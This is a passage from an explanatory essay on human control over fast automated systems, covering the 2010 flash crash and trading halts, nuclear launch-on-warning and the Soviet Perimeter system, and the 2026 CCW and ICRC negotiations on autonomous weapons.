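High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. There were few other buyers, so they traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with this rule increases its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if there are no new buyers.

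| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
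| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index is down almost 1,000 points for the day, about 600 of them lost in five minutes |
| 3:07 | The index has regained most of those 600 points |

The five-second pause seems to have worked because it interrupted trading between the programs and let new buyers place orders. So a halt can help even when it is too short for a person to diagnose the crash and make a decision.

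Trading in individual shares was more disrupted. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers from a market that was still open. Some shares then sold at placeholder bids as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

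People still argue about the cause, but they mostly disagree about what started the fall, and the case for a common pause doesn't depend on the answer. The futures exchange disputed that the fund's program was to blame. American prosecutors later said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed by placing orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

In June 2010 regulators began requiring a five-minute pause in trading of a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Starting in 2013, they replaced this rule with moving price limits. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

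Trading halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to work out what some funds were worth. People who expect a pause may also act sooner because of it. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before a halt stopped trading.

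### Why nobody can halt a war

A stock exchange can impose a halt because every order passes through its computers. It can stop all traders at the same moment, see whether they comply, and cancel some trades afterwards. Most traders accept this because they want to trade again the next day.

No one has that position between two armies. Either side could use a pause to reload or move its forces, and neither can easily check whether the other's software has stopped. An army that paused alone might not stop the fighting, just as the trading firms' caution in 2010 did not stop the fall in prices. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it doesn't control the weapons, and any permanent member can veto the demand.

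Kania suggests that states build something like circuit breakers into their own systems, particularly for cyber operations, where direct human control may be impossible. For example, a drone swarm could stop after a fixed number of attacks until a commander renews its authority. In the example of the two rivals, a limit on either side's response would stop the escalation. But an enemy who discovered the limit could launch a larger attack than the defenders' systems were allowed to answer. A limit is therefore easier to accept on retaliation than on shooting down incoming missiles.

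States can also agree on ways to talk before fighting spreads. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link the next year. A link like this helps only if the weapons leave leaders enough time to use it.

### Nuclear weapons

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. After the military detects and assesses the attack, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch US missiles from their underground silos before the attack destroys them. If the warning is false, launching them starts a nuclear war.

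Stanislav Petrov faced an earlier stage of this decision when he dismissed the Soviet false alarm in 1983. Kania calls his judgement a guess based partly on gut instinct, and notes that another officer might have trusted the computer. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. His rule that a small attack was probably a false alarm would not have caught the American false alarm of 9 November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into a warning centre's computers and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. Giving officers separate evidence and a few minutes to check it is a better safeguard than relying on one of them to guess correctly.

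Waiting also makes sense because real attacks are so rare that most alarms are false. If a warning system raises a serious false alarm once every ten years, and a real surprise attack comes once every 1,000 years, only about 1 percent of alarms are real. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, but a mistaken launch would be just as disastrous.

Launching quickly also does less good than tripping a reactor quickly, because it doesn't stop the missiles already on their way. It may destroy some that the enemy has kept back, but mostly it carries out a threat that was meant to prevent the attack. For the threat to work, the enemy must believe that retaliation will come, but it doesn't have to come within ten minutes.

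The Soviet Union automated part of this threat with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman, who drew on interviews with people involved, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether the military command was still in contact. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered removing the officers but decided against it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

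Perimeter is often called a "dead hand", though on this account people took the last step. Its defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. That is plausible, but only if the sensors and communications worked properly. An accidental explosion that also cut contact could have given the officers launch authority when no attack had occurred. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it did little to deter anyone.

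In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own dead hand. They thought hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time, and proposed an automated system that would carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

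On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their countries' first joint statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It has no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later, so its value now depends on whether the present governments choose to follow it. It also doesn't cover how much AI may shape the warning a leader sees, and a president with five minutes to approve a computer's assessment would still technically be in control.

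### Forces that survive a first strike

A more reliable way to protect human control is to remove the need for a fast decision. The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy can't easily find. If an attack destroyed every missile silo, the submarines could still retaliate hours or days later, so a president who doubts a warning can wait to see whether anything explodes.

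Suppose a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, and losing the silo missiles in a real attack would be as bad as a million deaths. The president should then launch on warning only if the probability of a real attack is above 99 percent. If waiting meant losing every weapon, and that were as bad as 100 million deaths, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. The figures are invented, but a country with submarines does have much less to lose by waiting.

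Britain has organised its whole nuclear force this way. It has kept at least one armed submarine at sea since 1969, and the government says the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. Like a reactor setpoint, the instructions are decided in advance, but a person still has to interpret the situation and carry them out.

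Submarines solve the problem only if communications and a chain of command also survive to give them orders. An enemy might also learn to find the submarines. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) warns that a state could adopt untested technology or a riskier doctrine merely because it believed an opponent's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. Several contributors recommend older remedies, including keeping fewer weapons ready to launch and promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

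Taking missiles off alert could create a new deadline in a crisis, because each side might hurry to make its missiles ready before the other did. Submarines at sea reduce this danger because they don't have to be ready first.

### Whether one side can slow down alone

Defenders of faster weapons reply that a state can't simply choose to have more time, because it may lose if its opponent automates and it doesn't. Kania accepts that keeping a human fully in the loop may become a major liability in some situations. Some of Boulanin's contributors fear that states will lower their safety standards to keep a technological lead.

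The reply is strongest when the enemy's weapons are already attacking. Ukraine can't make Russian drones fly more slowly by slowing its own defences. It is weaker when a state can make itself harder to hurt, since this buys time whether or not the opponent cooperates:

| Measure | Does the opponent have to cooperate? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Placing radars further out to detect missiles sooner | No | Attacks on the radars, or faster missiles |
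| Keeping retaliatory forces on submarines | No | Better ways to find submarines or cut their communications |
| Limiting how far an automatic system may retaliate | No, but it is safer if both do | An enemy that exploits the limit |
| Taking nuclear missiles off alert | It works best if both do | A race to re-arm in a crisis |
| Pausing automatic attacks during a conflict | Yes | Cheating that nobody can detect |

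Some of these measures are expensive, and a small country may be unable to afford submarines or distant radars. Others require giving up an advantage. A fleet that stays further from a hostile coast, for example, has less influence there. A government may reasonably decide that the extra time isn't worth the expense or the lost advantage. It would then be choosing to rely on automatic weapons, and would have to defend that choice against the alternatives.

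## What international rules on autonomous weapons would require

Governments must already follow the law of war when they use automatic weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed for more than ten years whether to write such a treaty, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

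The best-known proposals classify weapons by what they attack and how well people can control the results. They don't exempt weapons that must act quickly, but a ship's automatic gun could remain lawful, mainly because of what it shoots at and where.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, the duration of use, the area covered and the scale of force. It also wants armies to use them away from civilians, with a person who can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

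The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft clauses for two of these rules. One would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile, the set of features the weapon searches for, represents people. The ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so it wouldn't cover a missile that searches for warships, even though it could kill their crews.

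The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, and wants it to apply in all circumstances. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. Better software might one day reduce the risk to surrendering soldiers, but it wouldn't stop the weapons from spreading.

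The other clause would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Unlike these, some civilian objects are lawful targets only temporarily. For example, an army may borrow a civilian bus to move soldiers and return it before a weapon finds it. This clause would have ruled out the Russian drone's attack on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, even if the military was using its fuel.

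### How missile defence could stay within the limits

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the open sea fits these limits fairly well. An anti-ship missile is a military objective by nature and carries no people. The gun opens fire at about 3.7 kilometres, so at any moment it can attack only within an area of about 43 square kilometres around the ship. The crew can turn the gun off if a ferry approaches.

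Suppose a loitering munition flies at 50 metres per second for two and a half hours and can detect a radar up to 5 kilometres away on either side. It would search about 4,500 square kilometres, roughly 100 times the area the gun can reach. Limiting the flight to ten minutes would cut this to 300 square kilometres.

A time limit also keeps the commander's information from going out of date. If civilians come close to a radar once every ten hours on average, the chance that some arrive during a two-and-a-half-hour search is about 22 percent, compared with less than 2 percent during a ten-minute search. A ship's gun may stay in automatic mode all night, but its crew can keep checking the surroundings. For a supervised weapon, limiting the time between these checks would make more sense than limiting the total time the weapon is switched on.

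The gun might still break the rule on targets, because it selects objects by speed and course without identifying them as missiles. Whether it complies would depend on the minimum speed the crew sets and whether light aircraft fly nearby, so lawyers would have to examine the gun's settings and location as well as its design.

The requirement that a person be able to intervene "in time" is also ambiguous. If it means that a person must be able to stop each mistaken shot, it would ban active protection systems on tanks and probably automatic ship guns, because both fire too quickly for that. If it means that a person must be able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon, both could comply.

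### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. The phrase is hard to oppose, so it won wide support before there was any agreement on what it meant.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to define meaningful human control more precisely in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users to have accurate information about the weapon and where they would use it. People also had to be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody had to be accountable for the result. Stop Killer Robots (2026) likewise treats users' understanding of how a weapon functions as a key part of meaningful control.

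These conditions leave open whether a person must approve each attack. The best reason to require approval is that the person sees the current situation and may notice an ambulance that wasn't there at launch. But a crew can't approve each shot against a salvo of fast missiles, and an operator who takes two seconds to accept a computer's suggestion contributes very little.

The alternative is to control the weapon beforehand by limiting its targets and where and when it may fire, much as an engineer chooses a trip setpoint. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes an older summary by the chair of the CCW talks, in which a commander or operator would exercise judgement over the operational context, partly through constraints. This works well if the commander can predict what will happen within the limits, as at sea, but much less well in a town.

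Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If each burst from a ship's gun is a separate attack, a rule requiring human control over every attack would make the automatic mode hard to justify. If turning on the gun for the night begins a single attack, one human decision satisfies the rule. But someone could then also describe a week-long search for tanks across a whole province as a single attack. Limits on duration, area and scale stop a commander from using one decision to authorize attacks in circumstances that nobody could have foreseen at the time.

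### The expert text of September 2026

The CCW's group of governmental experts spent 30 days over three years negotiating what a set of rules might contain. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, although the talks ran past midnight. The text isn't binding.

After years of trying, the experts agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, though it doesn't by itself ban anything. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) quotes an earlier draft, which covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told delegates shortly before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. On that reading, it is hard to exclude Phalanx just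 because it is defensive.

In den Bosch also made essentially the same distinction as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category of targets. A weapon that finds its own targets within a category counts as autonomous.

The experts settled on the phrase "control and human judgment" for the human role. Delegates repeated it the following week at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch described this control and judgment as a requirement, meant to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The Italian delegate said people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow limits set beforehand.

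The order of the words was in dispute. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the agreed phrase it comes only before "judgment", so a government could try to argue that a machine may supply some of the control. Türkiye said on 4 September that it didn't read the text as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Other delegations don't have to accept that reading, so states can agree on the phrase and still disagree about what it requires.

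The experts dropped several stronger provisions to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists some of them:

| What the experts removed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | A commander can't set useful limits for a weapon that behaves unpredictably |
| Traceability and explainability | Investigators need to find out why a weapon attacked |
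| Design and development | Designers make many of the choices that determine whether a supervisor can intervene |
| Ethical considerations | Some objections don't depend on accuracy |

Norway added that the experts left out a requirement for a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Without it, after a commander approved a search for one type of radar, the weapon might widen the search itself. Existing law might forbid the resulting attack anyway, but an explicit rule would require the designer to prevent it.

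Delegations disagreed even over single words. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, stated that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records in den Bosch explaining why he removed a paragraph that Austria's delegate identified as the one on manufacturing. He said some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

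### The review conference of November 2026

The experts sent their report to a CCW review conference, held about every five years. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. The conference ended early on 21 November without adopting their plan. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

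The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, they will develop an instrument on how to apply and implement the law of war, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The new mandate goes beyond listing what an instrument might contain, but it could still result in voluntary guidelines.

The outcome is close to what the United States requested in September. Its delegate wanted a multi-year mandate to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons and what states should do to comply with it. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States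 had sought flexibility on human judgement.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but thinks each state should decide how to exercise that control. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why a state would need to keep weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

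The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding agreement immediately. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some systems and regulating others (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Stop Killer Robots later called the result watered down, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, considered it a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remains possible.

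Supporters of a treaty are in the majority. More than 95 countries backed one during the conference, by Stop Killer Robots' count. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument, according to Anews. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the General Assembly has 193 members, many of them outside the CCW, and a state can favour an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

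These majorities can't force a decision in the CCW, where a single party can block one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan for binding rules. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested, or to a separate conference.

Singapore made the best case for staying in the CCW when it argued at the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using these weapons. The history of landmines gives both sides some support. Governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated a landmine ban outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but trade in the mines still fell sharply. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Finland, Poland and the three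 Baltic states to leave the treaty. A ban without the major powers can change what many armies do, but members may abandon it when a powerful neighbour hasn't joined.

### Three weapons under the proposed rules

The table applies the proposals to three weapons: a ship's gun that fires at missiles, a loitering munition such as Harpy that searches for radars, and a drone that selects people to attack. It also includes a strict rule that a person must approve every attack. The rows for the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots are interpretations, because neither organization has published a complete treaty text.

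| Rule | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that selects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Allowed only in manual mode | Banned unless it asks first | Banned unless it asks first |
| ICRC proposal | Probably allowed at sea | Allowed only against military radars and within tight limits | Banned |
| Stop Killer Robots' proposal | Probably allowed, with restrictions | Depends on whether people can meaningfully control it | Banned |
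| September 2026 expert text | Allowed if its use is lawful | Allowed if its use is lawful | No general ban, but its use must be lawful |
| Existing law only, as Russia prefers | Allowed if its use is lawful | Allowed if its use is lawful | No general ban, but its use must be lawful |

The last two rows look alike because the expert text mainly restates existing law. It adds practical measures for keeping people in control and reducing risk, but governments are free to ignore it. A drone that can't distinguish fighters from civilians would be unlawful in most places under either row. If its owner claims a drone can distinguish them, the ICRC would ban it without waiting for test results, while under existing law the attacker would first have to judge whether it was good enough for the place and the mission.

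The radar-hunting munition is the hardest case. A military radar is a permitted target under the ICRC's proposal, but the munition detects a radio signal, which could also come from an airport radar that serves both civilian and military aircraft. It may also find a purely military radar on the roof of a hospital. A commander can consider these possibilities beforehand when sending the munition to a small area of desert for ten minutes, but can't do so reliably when sending it over a city for two hours. The ICRC hasn't said how many minutes or square kilometres would be acceptable, and the right numbers would depend on the place.

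It is also unclear exactly which weapons the ban on targeting people would cover. A designer could train a drone to detect rifles and argue that its target profile represents an object. The ICRC's wording seems broad enough to prevent this, since the drone would normally fire because someone carrying a rifle had appeared. A drone trained to detect motorcycles is harder to classify. Motorcycles are objects, but the separate limit on targets would rule out most of them because they aren't military by nature.

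The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people, even in emergencies. The ban would cover an automatic sentry gun that might protect soldiers from attackers who are only seconds away. The soldiers could keep the gun if one of them had to approve each shot, though that person might be too slow in a sudden ambush. The ban would leave soldiers with this risk in order to protect civilians and people trying to surrender.
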